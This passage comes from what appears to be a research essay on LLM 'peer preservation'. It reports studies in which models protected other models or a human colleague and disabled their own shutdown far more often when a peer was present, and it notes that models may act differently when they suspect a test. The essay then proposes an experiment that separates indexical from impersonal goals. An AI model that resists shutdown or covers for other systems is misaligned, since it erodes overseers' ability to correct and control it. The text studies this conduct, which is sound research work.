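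Models protected trusted partners more than uncooperative ones, which suggests an agent-relative goal. But a record of working well together is also evidence that the other model is useful, so an agent-neutral goal could produce the same behavior.

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication with five of the models, found the same trend in most scenarios, although its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points. It then replaced the second model with a human employee who would lose his job if he got a bad grade. The four models tested this way protected the employee about as much as they had protected a model. This makes it less likely that "I" refers to AI systems in general, or that the models were loyal to their own kind. The result is consistent with a broad reluctance to harm a colleague, or with imitation of the many people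 in stories who cover for their colleagues.

Models also disabled their own shutdown more often when another model was present. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Pro did so in 1% of trials when alone and in 31% when another model was present. Yang compared the two situations directly and found larger increases, from 1% to 43% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash.

If these models had wanted to keep running for their own sake, they would have had the same reason to do so when alone. Kahn says that Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its peer would "lose its partner" if Gemini were shut down, which makes Gemini's survival a means to something else. But the reasoning a model writes may not be what produced its behaviour. Dawn Song, who led the original research, told Kahn that her team doesn't know why the models do this. The possible explanations in the team's paper include role-play,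 patterns in the training text, an overgeneralized idea of harm and a real motive to preserve.

### An experiment that would separate the goals

To tell an impersonal goal from an indexical one, we have to vary who does the work separately from how well it gets done. Migliarini and colleagues varied both the model's role and the size of the candidate's lead. But the candidate was always better on average, and the scores measured general ability rather than performance on the specific job.

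Suppose instead that a model and a rival have each translated the same hundred leaflets for a hospital, and a pharmacist has counted the correct translations in each set. The model chooses which set the hospital will print, and the system that produced the chosen set keeps the job. Because the work is already finished, the model has little reason to doubt how well its rival did. The experimenters vary the counts so that the rival's set is sometimes worse than the model's, sometimes equal and sometimes better.

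Let *g* be the number of leaflets by which the rival is ahead. A third system with no stake in the choice may still want some lead before it changes translators, because changing is a nuisance. Call this lead *c*. Let *d* be the number of leaflets by which the model underestimates its rival's lead, and let *b* be the number it would give up to keep the job itself. The model will hand over the job when:

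g > c + d + b

If the third system switches when the lead is more than two leaflets, and the model switches only when the lead is more than seven, then *d* and *b* add up to five. The experimenters can also ask the model how many leaflets it thinks each system got right. If its answers understate the rival's lead by three, then *d* is three and *b* is two. If the model accepts the pharmacist's counts, *b* is five.

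If the model's goal about leaflets is purely impersonal, *b* should be zero. If its goal is indexical, *b* should be above zero and should favour the other system if the model comes to believe that it is that system. If *b* still favours the same system after the swap, the model favours that system by name. The experimenters should also vary whether the losing system is shut down or given another job of equal value. A model that wants to be the translator will give up leaflets in either case, but one that only wants to keep running will do so only when losing means being shut down.

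The same method could show what "me" covers. Starting with equal counts, the experimenters could offer the model each change in the archivist's table and see how many leaflets it would give up to avoid that change. If it gives up some to avoid a new model but none to avoid a new conversation or a new character, its concern is for the model. If it gives up leaflets only to avoid a new conversation, its concern is for the current conversation.

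The model might still behave differently because it suspects a test. Uuk and colleagues found no study whose results they could confidently extend to ordinary use, so the choice should come up during ordinary-looking work. The experimenters should also compare runs with and without hints that the task is a test. If *b* depends on the hints, we can't assume it will be the same in real use.

To check for imitation, the experimenters could ask the model to choose on behalf of a human translator who is about to lose her job. If it gives up as many leaflets for her as it does for itself, it may just be writing what people in that position usually say. But it could still have an indexical goal, because on the persona views the assistant is a character that the model plays, and the character may have goals of its own. Goldstein and Lederman, whom Beckmann and Butlin discuss, hold that a system has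 a desire if treating it as having one predicts its behaviour well enough. By that standard, the experimenters would need to check whether *b* stays roughly the same when they change the wording, the task and the time the model has to reason.
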